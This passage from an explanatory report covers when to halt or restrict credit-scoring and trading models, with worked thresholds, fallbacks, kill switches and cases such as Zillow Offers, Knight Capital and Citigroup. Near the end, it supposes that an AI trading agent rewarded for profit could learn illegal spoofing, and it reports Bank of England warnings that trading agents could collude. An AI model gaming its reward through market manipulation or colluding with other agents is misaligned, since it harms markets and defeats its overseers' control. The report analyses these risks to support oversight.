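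Speed matters because a broken input can do far more damage than ordinary drift. If the fault makes the model approve everyone, the lender would make about 133 loans a day to people it normally refuses. Each loan has an expected loss of $1,400, as calculated earlier, so the fault would cost about $187,000 a day.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Most alarms are statistical, and the lender has to allow for the chance that the model is fine. Take one month of 6,000 loans:

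| What makes the decisions | Expected defaults |
| --- | --- |
| A sound model | 240 |
| A degraded model | 300 |
| The fallback | 276 |

Suppose it takes a month to find out whether the model has degraded. The lender should halt if the expected loss from continuing for that month is greater than the loss under the fallback plus the cost of switching. If *p* is the probability that the model has degraded, continuing leads to 240 + 60*p* expected defaults, compared with 276 under the fallback. If switching costs nothing, the lender should halt when *p* is above 60%.

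Switching usually costs money because it takes staff time and some applicants give up. At the earlier figure of $8,000 per default, a switching cost of $96,000 equals 12 defaults and raises the threshold to 80%. If switching costs more than $192,000, halting for a month loses money even when the lender is certain that the model has degraded.

A quick diagnosis weakens the case for halting. In one week, a degraded model causes only 15 extra defaults and the fallback causes nine. With a switching cost of $48,000, the threshold for halting would be 100%, compared with 70% if the diagnosis took a month.

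The lender also needs to know how likely a model is to be degraded after an alarm. Suppose 5% of models like this one are degraded at any time, and the monitor raises an alarm for 80% of degraded models and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are degraded and 40 of those set off an alarm, but so do 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, come from degraded models. At that probability, continuing with the model leads to about 258 expected defaults and switching to the fallback leads to 276, so halting would cost roughly $146,000 more than continuing, before any switching cost.

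A 30% probability that the model is degraded can still justify restricting its use. Suppose 45 of the 60 extra defaults from a degraded model would occur among the 1,200 borrowers closest to the cut-off. The fallback would produce nine more defaults in this group than a sound model. Handing over only these cases therefore reduces expected defaults when *p* is above 9/45, or 20%. At 30%, it prevents an expected 4.5 defaults a month while the lender investigates.

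These thresholds depend on several estimates:

- **How common degradation is.** The 5% is a guess, and it should rise when something has obviously changed. If a data supplier has just altered its format and the lender puts the initial chance at 20%, the same alarm raises it to 67%.
- **How bad the fault is.** If a degraded model would give 360 defaults instead of 300, the threshold with free switching falls from 60% to 30%.
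- **How good the fallback is.** A fallback that gave 258 defaults would also lower the threshold to 30%. One that gave 300 would make halting pointless.

A second alarm from unrelated data, with the same error rates, would raise the probability from 30% to 77%. But two charts that rely on the same credit bureau's file don't count as two pieces of evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the model is at fault. If a recession raises defaults by a quarter for everyone, the model leads to 300 defaults and the fallback to 345. Halting would then cause 45 more defaults, and the lender should tighten its cut-off instead. This is a strong reason to check, before halting the model, whether defaults have also risen on loans approved by other methods.

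### Adding fairness to the sum

A sum that counts only defaults would never halt the unfair model described earlier, which gives group B 120 fewer loans a month and group A 120 more.

To include fairness, the lender has to assign a dollar value to the harm. Suppose it values each loan that group B wrongly loses at $4,000, half the cost of a default. A month of the faulty model then costs as much as 60 defaults. If the fallback treats group B as the sound model did, its only cost is the 36 extra defaults, and the threshold is again 60%. If the lender valued each lost loan at $2,400 or less, halting would never be worthwhile.

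The fallback may be less fair than the model. Older models and simple scorecards often lack the data, such as bank transactions, that help people with short credit histories. Suppose the fallback gives group B 1,080 loans a month instead of the usual 1,120. Those 40 lost loans count as 20 defaults, which raises the fallback's total cost to 56 and the threshold to 93%. If it gave group B 48 fewer loans than usual, halting would never be worthwhile.

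When a model may have become both less accurate and less fair, the two costs add up to 120. Even with the less fair fallback, the threshold drops to 47%.

The $4,000 is a moral judgement, and reasonable people would choose different figures. Managers should choose one before an alarm, when they don't yet know which answer would be convenient. The figure applies only to suspected faults. A lender that knows its model is breaking discrimination law can't justify continuing to use it by showing that the alternative is more expensive.

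The lender may be able to avoid the choice by aiming a restriction at the likely cause. If it suspects that a supplier has misrecorded income from casual work, it can refer every refused applicant with such income to a reviewer. This helps group B without using group membership in any decision.

### Three levels and the problem of many triggers

The restriction and halt thresholds of 20% and 60% are probabilities, but staff need levels they can read off a chart. These might be the invented lender's first settings:

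| Measure | Usual value | Watch | Restriction | Halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running total of early missed payments | Below 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Error rate in the monthly sample of 400 files | 5% | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Group B's approval ratio | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

At the watch level, an analyst investigates the change and customers notice nothing. A sound model will exceed 6% on the sample in roughly one month in seven, which is tolerable when the review takes only a few hours of someone's time. A restriction affects customers, so it needs stronger evidence. Before halting on the approval ratio, the lender should also check that the model has changed, rather than the mix of applicants.

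As with a single chart, the lender should test these levels on its own past data and measure how long each would have taken to catch the faults it later found.

Adding measures makes false alarms more frequent. Suppose the lender tracks ten independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month. The chance of no false alarms in a year is 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30%. If any single measure could halt the model, the lender would therefore have about a 70% chance of halting a sound model at least once in a year.

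If one measure alone can trigger a halt, the lender would have to cut each measure's monthly false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.04% to bring that risk down to 5%, and it would then detect real faults much later. Halting only when at least two of the ten measures raise an alarm in the same month works better. The chance of two or more false alarms in a month is 0.43%, or 5% over a year. A fault that shows up in only one measure would never trigger a halt under this rule, but it could still trigger a restriction.

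Real measures, such as scores and inputs, tend to move together, so their false alarms do too. The true yearly risk is therefore less than 70% from single measures and more than 5% under the two-measure rule. Choosing measures that use different data, such as repayments, reviewers' findings and approval rates, keeps the risks closer to those figures.

### Who may stop the model

Someone must have the authority to act on these levels. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, by Duffus and May (2026) of the compliance-software company Wolters Kluwer, argues that a kill switch needs a named owner, clear conditions for using it and a person who will explain the failure to the regulator. Duffus and May warn that a committee sharing this authority tends to stall when speed matters.

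At the invented lender, the head of model risk and a deputy on every shift might be able to halt the model without asking anyone. The head of sales shouldn't make that decision, because a halt makes the sales team miss its targets. Anyone with the authority also needs to know that a halt in good faith won't count against them if the alarm proves false, since most alarms will be false.

When a bank buys its model from a supplier, the supplier may be the only one able to switch it off. Duffus and May point out that a named owner has no real power if the contract doesn't grant it, and that older software contracts usually don't. They recommend contracts that require prompt notice of incidents and of any change to the model. A bank can also put its own switch between the supplier's model and its loan system, so that it can ignore the model's output even if the supplier doesn't respond.

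The cost of delay determines whether a halt should wait for a person to confirm it. At the invented lender, a degraded model causes about two extra defaults a day. If there is a 30% chance that the alarm is real, waiting a day for confirmation has an expected cost of $4,700. A day on the fallback costs $9,600 plus the cost of switching, so waiting is cheaper. The halt should be automatic for the broken input, which costs $187,000 a day.

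Requiring a person to confirm each halt can also fail, because when seven alarms in ten are false, someone who dismisses every one will be right 70% of the time and will probably stop reading them. People also hesitate to stop a system that earns money. A reasonable compromise is to apply restrictions automatically but have a halt wait for confirmation, with the halt going ahead anyway if nobody responds within, say, four hours. Anyone who cancels a halt should have to write down why, as reviewers do for overrides.

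### Choosing a fallback

A halt is only as good as whatever replaces the model. Duffus and May write that if managers won't disable a failing system because the business would stop with it, the kill switch "exists only on paper". The options they list include manual processing, fallback rules and alternative systems. For a lender, the main choices are these:

| Fallback | Time to start | Main weakness |
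| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier model | Minutes, if it still runs | May have the same fault, or need data the lender no longer buys |
| Simple scorecard | Minutes | Less accurate, and sometimes less fair |
| Manual decisions | Hours | Far too slow for normal volumes |
| No new lending | At once | Gives up all profit and turns away good borrowers |

An earlier model is usually the best fallback when a recent update caused the fault, but it's a poor one when conditions have changed, because its training data are even older. A scorecard gives points for a few facts, such as income and recent missed payments. It has fewer inputs that can fail, and a person can check any of its decisions by hand.

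Manual decisions work only for small numbers of applications. The lender receives 500 each working day, and its five reviewers can read 100. After a week, 2,000 files are waiting, and the reviewers would need four weeks to clear them even if no more arrived. After a month the backlog is 8,000 files, and the last applicant in the queue will wait about four months. The best applicants are likely to leave first, because other lenders will take them. A workable mix is to let the scorecard decide the 8,000 clearest cases each month and give reviewers the other 2,000.

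Ordinary drift seldom justifies stopping all new lending. A sound model earns the lender about $4.1 million a month, and a degraded one with a 5% default rate still earns $3.6 million. On profit alone, the lender should stop lending only if it expects more than 12.5% of its loans to default. It might also stop if it suspects an intrusion or a serious breach of the law and has no safe fallback ready.

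The lender can keep its fallback working by always sending it a random 2% of applications. This adds less than one default a month, at a cost of about $5,800, and staff will notice if the fallback breaks. After a year the lender would know the fallback's default rate to within about one percentage point. That is precise enough to reveal a bad fallback but not to tell 4.6% from 5%, so the 60% threshold will always be rough.

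### Repairing past decisions

To correct decisions the faulty model has already made, the lender first needs to work out when the fault began, using change logs or the last time a running total was zero. It can then run a corrected model on every application since that date and compare the results with the original decisions.

Suppose the fault that denied group B 120 loans a month lasted three months, so the lender wrongly turned away 360 people. Reviewing their files at $35 each costs $12,600. If a third of them still want a loan and their default risk is 8%, the lender can expect to earn $43,200 from lending to them. Reviewing the files and making these loans would pay for itself and also reach people who never thought of appealing. The lender should write to the people it wrongly turned away without asking them to apply again, and should correct any records it has passed to others.

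Loans that the model should have refused are harder to put right, because the lender can't simply take the money back. But it can lower credit limits that borrowers haven't reached, set aside money for losses and offer easier repayment terms before borrowers miss a payment. If the model charged people too much because it overstated their risk, the lender can refund the difference.

The fallback also makes mistakes, so once the model is back in use, the lender should run it on the applications the fallback refused and contact any applicants the model would have approved. The lender should also mark the loans made during the halt so that nobody trains a new model on them as if they were ordinary data.

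### Restarting the model

The lender needs to set the conditions for a restart before a halt happens, because pressure to resume lending grows every day the halt lasts. It might require three tests.

The first condition for restarting is that someone has found the cause and shown that the repair removes it. The repaired model should make the right decision on the cases that went wrong. Sometimes an investigation finds nothing because there was no fault. If it would find a real fault 80% of the time and it finds none, the probability of a fault falls from 30% to about 8%. Restarting is then sensible, as long as the lender keeps the model at the watch level.

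In the second test, the repaired model scores every application while the fallback makes the decisions. One week of applications is enough to measure group B's approval ratio to within about 0.08, so a true ratio of 0.92 would be easy to distinguish from 0.80. The test can show repayment only for applicants the fallback approves.

The third is a gradual return, perhaps with 10% of applications for two weeks, then half, then all. Small shares reveal only large faults. At 10%, the model approves 600 loans a month, of which nine should have an early missed payment. A degraded model would produce about 11, which is too small a difference to detect. At half, the numbers are 45 and 56, which is still weak evidence and takes three months to arrive. Keeping the other half of applications on the fallback for those three months costs about $432,000.

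So a lender can't wait for repayments to prove that its model is sound, and has to rely mostly on the first test. If it has found a specific fault, such as a wrong unit in a data feed, it can return to full volume within weeks. If it has only a plausible guess at the cause, the slower return is probably worth the money. In both cases, someone other than the model's developers should approve the restart.

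### Zillow's late stop

Zillow, a US property website, started Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes for cash, renovate them and resell them at a small margin. An algorithm helped set its offers. It had to predict prices three to six months ahead, so it found out about its mistakes faster than most lenders do, though far more slowly than a trading firm.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 18 October it confirmed that it had paused purchases, which it blamed on a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

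That is about $100 million for each month of buying. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. It had presumably already agreed to buy most of them, which shows how a halt can stop new decisions without ending existing commitments.

Zillow said at the time that it couldn't forecast prices well enough. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," said its chief executive, Rich Barton, according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021).

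Two later explanations come from a lawsuit by investors, and both sides have an interest in how the events are explained. In a petition to the US Supreme Court, Zillow (2026) says it raised its offers when prices were rising quickly, to avoid offering sellers too little. When the market slowed in the summer of 2021, those increases pushed its offers above what the homes would later sell for.

The investors suing Zillow give a different account. Their lawyers' *Brief in Opposition* (Hagens Berman, 2026) alleges that from March 2021 managers added as much as 7% to the algorithm's prices under Project Ketchup, a secret effort to catch up with competitors. It also alleges that Zillow was already planning to close the business when it announced the pause. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises a further allegation, that Zillow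 caused its own renovation backlog by cutting what it paid contractors. That order allowed the investors to sue as a group but did not decide whether the allegations are true.

Zillow asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision to let the investors sue as a group, but on 5 October 2026 the court refused to hear the case (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026). The trial is set for 13 September 2027 (Real Estate News, 2026), so no court has yet tested either account.

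In both accounts, people had raised the prices the algorithm produced. If the investors are right about the amounts, checking only the algorithm's forecasts could have missed much of the problem. A firm in this position should monitor the price it pays, including any manual adjustment, and give every adjustment an expiry date.

Zillow could also have used a faster signal than completed sales by comparing each home's list price with its purchase price as soon as it listed the home. By the end of October, outside analysts were reporting that Zillow had listed about two-thirds of its homes for less than it had paid. It could also have tied the number of homes it bought to the number it had sold, since a firm that buys three homes for every one it sells adds risk much faster than it learns whether its prices are right.

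Redfin, a competitor, says it restricted its buying much earlier. RealTrends (2021) quotes its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, as saying that the company began to lower its offers in March 2021 because it expected price rises to slow. Redfin's property division made a profit of about $20,000 that quarter. This is weak evidence for early restriction, since Kelman was speaking just after a rival's failure and Redfin sold only 388 homes in the quarter. Redfin closed its own home-buying business in November 2022.

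### What US guidance says about a failing model

US bank regulators let banks decide whether to repair or halt a model. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, replacing a standard from 2011.

SR 26-2 says that a model that no longer performs as expected may warrant an overlay, an adjustment or redevelopment, depending on the bank's policy. An overlay is a manual change to a model's output, like the increases that Zillow's managers allegedly made to its offers. The guidance also mentions recalibration, but it never mentions halting a model or preparing a fallback. It does suggest limits on use or closer monitoring, but for a model that a bank has to use before it has finished validating it.

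The guidance isn't binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, says supervisors won't criticize banks for failing to comply. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it had the force of law. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it would hardly affect a firm like the invented lender.

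A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their general risk controls for these systems, and the agencies say they plan to ask for information about how banks use them. The guidance would cover the credit models in this section's examples but not an agent that gathers an applicant's documents and recommends a decision, even though such an agent can fail in more ways.

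The guidance also excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them. A fallback such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments this year" would not count as a model, so a bank that follows only SR 26-2 might never test it.

Leaving the details to banks is reasonable, because the right thresholds depend on loan volumes and fallbacks that regulators can't know. But regulators could have used the guidance to ask banks to write down when they would stop a model and what would replace it, without setting the numbers themselves. A bank can now keep adding overlays to a failing model for months and still follow the guidance.

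### Whether banks are ready to stop a model

The surveys suggest that many banks haven't prepared, though none measures this directly. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals which of four areas of incident response their bank was least prepared for. Of these, 38% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures, 34% chose kill switches, and fewer than one in six chose customer remediation, which includes repairing past decisions.

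The American Banker headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* overstates this result. The 72% is the sum of the top two answers to a question that made each respondent choose one weakest area. The 34% who chose kill switches could therefore include a bank with a good switch but even better plans elsewhere, and leave out a bank with no switch but worse problems in reporting.

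ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) asked more direct questions, but its respondents worked in many industries. It found that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, and 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt one after a security incident. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports that 32% thought they could do so within an hour. Some of those who didn't know may work in jobs that don't involve shutting systems down. In Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), only 18% of bank executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls.

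All three organisations sell products, training or advice on managing AI, so they benefit if banks feel unprepared. Still, the findings are plausible, because a bank can run a model for years without needing to stop it.

A bank learns more about itself by rehearsing a halt than from any survey. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control". Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warned in the same article that pulling a system offline without a fallback is itself an incident. He recommends slowing the system first, then constraining it, then adding human review, and stopping it completely only as the last step.

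Twice a year, the hypothetical lender could run an unannounced drill in which it raises a false alarm and moves 5% of its applications to the fallback for a day. It should record how long the named person takes to respond, how long the switch takes, whether the supplier answers, and how many files are waiting by evening. One of the two drills should take place at night or on a public holiday, when the usual staff are away.

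## Automatic halts in trading

A faulty trading system can lose more in a minute than its owner earns in a day, so a halt that needs human confirmation may come too late. Trading firms and exchanges therefore set most limits in advance and let software enforce them. An order must first pass the firm's own limits. The exchange then applies a price limit for that share, and another rule can pause the whole market. The firm can also cut off its system at any time with a kill switch.

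### Limits before an order leaves the firm

Suppose a fund wants to sell 200,000 shares worth $10 million, or $50 each. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so an algorithm splits this "parent" order into 400 "child" orders of 500 shares and sends them out over the day. Each child order is worth $25,000.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), lists five controls that firms must apply before an order reaches an exchange. The limits below are invented to suit this order.

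| Control | Limit | Mistake it would catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price collar | Within 3% of the last price | Offering the shares at $5 instead of $50 |
| Maximum value | $50,000 per child order, $20 million per parent | Typing 10 million as the number of shares, which makes a $500 million order |
| Maximum volume | 1,000 shares per child order, 400,000 per parent | An extra zero |
| Message limit | 50 messages a second | A program that sends and cancels orders in a loop |
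| Execution throttle | 450 child orders, then a stop until a person restarts it | An algorithm that keeps selling after it has finished |

Checking only the child orders won't catch an algorithm that gets stuck and keeps sending them. If it sends 4,000 orders of $25,000 each, it will try to sell $100 million of shares, and every order will look normal. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the size of the parent order too, and to compare the running total of child orders with it.

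A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it or get around it by splitting the order. A soft block has a lower threshold and only warns the trader, who may go ahead. ESMA requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones. It also suggests making the trader take a deliberate step to dismiss a warning, such as retyping the order's details. Firms should count how often each limit is triggered, since traders who see a warning fifty times a day will learn to click through it.

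### The firm's kill switch

Some faults produce orders that all pass these checks, so the firm also has to monitor its systems. EU rules require alerts within five seconds of a problem. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor the system, and ESMA doesn't count the head of the trading desk as independent. The response can range from stopping one algorithm in one share to using the kill switch to cancel every open order.

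An automatic trigger can stop trading much faster than a person can. If a firm's daily profit has a standard deviation of $200,000, the standard deviation for one minute of a 390-minute trading day is about $10,000, assuming the minutes are independent. A rule that stops trading after a loss of $150,000 within a minute would then almost never fire by chance. A fault that loses $10 million a minute would trigger it in about a second, while the firm would lose $50 million if a person took five minutes to react. In practice, losses cluster and prices jump on news, so the firm should base the limit on its own worst one-minute losses in the past.

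A kill switch stops new trades but leaves the firm's existing positions open. If the firm has bought $30 million of shares and is halfway through an offsetting sale, cancelling the rest of the sale leaves it exposed to a fall in the price. The plan for a halt should name someone who can reduce positions by hand, through a system that doesn't depend on the faulty one.

### Pauses for one share and for the whole market

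US exchanges limit how fast a single share's price can move. For most large companies, trades must take place within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and near the close. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

The market-wide rule depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close:

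| Fall | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute pause | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute pause | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% pauses can each happen only once a day. EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, but each exchange chooses its own thresholds.

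The limits on single shares were a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to the regulators' joint report, the main futures contract on the S&P 500 stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause. This is good evidence that even a very short pause can help when buyers have withdrawn only temporarily.

Pausing trading in many shares at once can make the funds that hold them hard to price. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Dealers pulled back from the funds because it is hard to price a fund of 100 shares, for example, when 20 of them have stopped trading.

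### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that have access to an exchange or provide it to others. A broker must set credit or capital limits in advance and block orders that would exceed them. It must also reject orders that are outside sensible limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. With few exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

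The EU rules are more specific about method. Firms must have each of the five controls in the table where it is relevant, a kill switch, and systems that can handle twice their recent peak volume. They must also review their own compliance every year. A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains responsible for it, and ESMA wants contracts that let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

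The February briefing isn't binding. It followed a 2024 review in which regulators found that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but that practices varied and weren't always robust.

Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA is concerned that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody tests. Suppose a model adjusts itself every night, and each adjustment makes its typical order 2% larger. If the firm retests only when a single adjustment exceeds 5%, it will never retest, even though the typical order will double in size after 35 trading days.

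The firm can avoid this by comparing each night's model with the last version it tested, not with the previous night's. The change would then pass 5% on the third night. The firm should run each new version on the same set of past trading days, including some very bad ones, and compare the orders it produces. Comparing parameters with an approved copy works for a fixed model but isn't much use for one that is meant to keep changing.

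### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing system received 212 ordinary customer orders and sent millions of orders to the market in response. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. By the end, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

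The fault began in the days before, when a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so customer orders now activated it. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a parent order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much had been filled and hadn't retested the function. The server therefore kept sending child orders indefinitely.

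Knight had several chances to stop it:

- **Before the market opened.** An internal system sent 97 emails to staff that mentioned the routing system and an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.
- **As orders left.** Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The running total that ESMA now expects would have caught the loop almost at once.
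- **As positions grew.** The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. At the average pace of that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.
- **During the response.** Knight had no adequate written plan for such an incident, so technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function too.

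Knight's pre-trade controls failed first. A working link between the account limit and the router would have kept the loss small even with the bad code in place, and disconnecting the router would also have limited the loss. Knight's revenue in 2011 was about $1.4 billion, or less than $6 million per trading day, while the fault cost roughly $10 million a minute. Shutting down for the day would therefore have cost less in revenue than the firm lost in one more minute of trading, though it might have driven customers away. A market-wide pause wouldn't have helped, because Knight was buying about as much as it was selling, so its trades were unlikely to push the index down.

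### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's algorithm worked as instructed, but a trader had entered the wrong instruction. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, the trader, who was in London, meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value. This created an order for $444 billion.

In 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority published their findings on a trader's $444 billion sell order. The order produced a pop-up with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the warnings at once without reading the rest. Other controls then blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across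 Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%.

Citigroup lost about $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

The soft block failed because its 711 warnings hid one important fact among hundreds of routine ones. A single line stating that the order was worth $444 billion would probably have worked better. The more serious gap was that no hard block applied to the basket as a whole. Even a $1 billion limit on its total value, far above the intended $58 million, would have rejected the order.

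The firm's monitoring was also too slow to escalate the alerts, so the trader who made the mistake had to stop the algorithm, and had time to do so only because it sold slowly. By then it had sold less than 1% of what it had received, but that was still 24 times the intended sale.

This crash led to the European review of pre-trade controls. It also shows that a firm using an AI system has to check the instructions that people or other systems give to the model, because a check on the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

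### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the index's fall reached 7% within about six minutes of reopening after the first pause. On 7 January, this took about two minutes, and the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

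The two thresholds were too close together, at two percentage points apart compared with six in the US. After the first pause, another two-point fall would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a strong reason to sell at once.

It is less clear that the rule caused the original falls. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, after the circuit breaker was removed, the index fell 5% again. But the speed of the second fall on both bad days is hard to explain without the rule.

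The US rule had a better month in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered the 7% pause on four days:

| Date | Time of the pause | Fall at the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never fell as much as 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had worked as intended and calmed the market, but its members had helped to design and run the system, so they weren't neutral judges. A pause gives people time to think but doesn't make them want to buy, and on three of the four days the market closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The closing prices don't show whether the pauses worked either, because nobody knows where the market would have closed without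 them.

### Does a limit attract prices?

People may sell sooner because they fear that trading will stop. This is called the magnet effect, and it would mean that a circuit breaker causes some of the price falls that trigger it.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) explains how a circuit breaker could make a trading halt more likely. In the model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. The optimists can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they sell shares beforehand to reduce their borrowing. This selling lowers the price, makes it more volatile and increases the chance that it reaches the limit that triggers the halt.

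Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether prices speed up as they approach a limit, which is known as the magnet effect. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found that share prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. Arak and Cook (1997), in *Do Daily Price Limits Act as Magnets?*, found, if anything, a slight calming effect in US Treasury bond futures. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect in Spain, where hitting a limit starts a short auction. Traders probably have less reason to rush when they expect trading to resume in a few minutes.

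The magnet effect is hard to identify because prices near a limit are already moving fast for other reasons. Suppose the market is down 6%, the limit is 7%, and the market's movements over the next hour have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Even if the market moves at random and nobody knows about the limit, it has about a 50% chance of reaching it within the hour. If bad news doubles the volatility, the chance rises to 74%. A researcher who sees the market hit its limit more often than usual on volatile days could easily attribute this to the magnet effect when the news caused it.

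A good study therefore has to estimate what prices would have done without the limit. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) came close to this by comparing futures on the same Japanese share index in Osaka and in Singapore, where the limits were looser. They found no sign that the stricter limits in Osaka pulled prices toward them. But traders in Osaka could still sell in Singapore, which investors can't do when a whole country's market closes.

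Market-wide pauses are also very rare. Three of the four in March 2020 came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so prices had very little time to approach the limit gradually. Only the pause on 18 March is a really useful case. The index fell 12% on 16 March without being drawn to the 13% limit, which is slight evidence against a strong effect.

The research supports keeping the thresholds for market-wide pauses well apart and making the pauses short, with a clear time for reopening, but it doesn't support scrapping them.

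### Watching what trading agents do

AI agents could make all of these problems develop faster. The Financial Markets Standards Board argues that there are practical limits to explaining how complex models reach their decisions, and that firms should put more effort into monitoring outputs. For example, a firm can soon check whether a price rose as a model forecast, even if it may not know why the model made that forecast. The fixed limits described earlier are set outside the AI, so they apply whatever the model does.

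Hard limits of this kind are sensible for a single firm and would have stopped both Knight and Citigroup. But an agent's normal outputs on ordinary days are weak evidence of how it will behave in a crisis. If an agent trades for 500 days without doing anything dangerous, its true rate of dangerous days could still be as high as 0.6%, or one or two a year. Firms also need to test agents in simulated crashes.

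Limits on each order would also miss some harmful patterns. The Financial Markets Standards Board describes how an agent rewarded for good trades might discover that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them moves prices in its favour. This is spoofing, which is illegal and can't be detected from any single order. The board considers existing rules mostly adequate, but it represents firms that trade, and that position is the least expensive one for them.

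### The Bank of England and a market-wide kill switch

The Bank of England is more worried about what many agents might do together. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In a letter to members of Parliament, the Bank denied that it was waiting to see what happened (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

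In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, listed several questions that simulations could explore (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). One was whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She didn't propose a rule, so Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, is fair only if readers take "explores" literally.

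In September, the governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote about advanced AI in general. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) uses the same term, "kill switch", in its headline, but the passages quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) are less specific. Bailey wanted rigorous testing, before and after a model goes into use, to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective".

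By November the warnings had become more pointed. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (Bank of England, 2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

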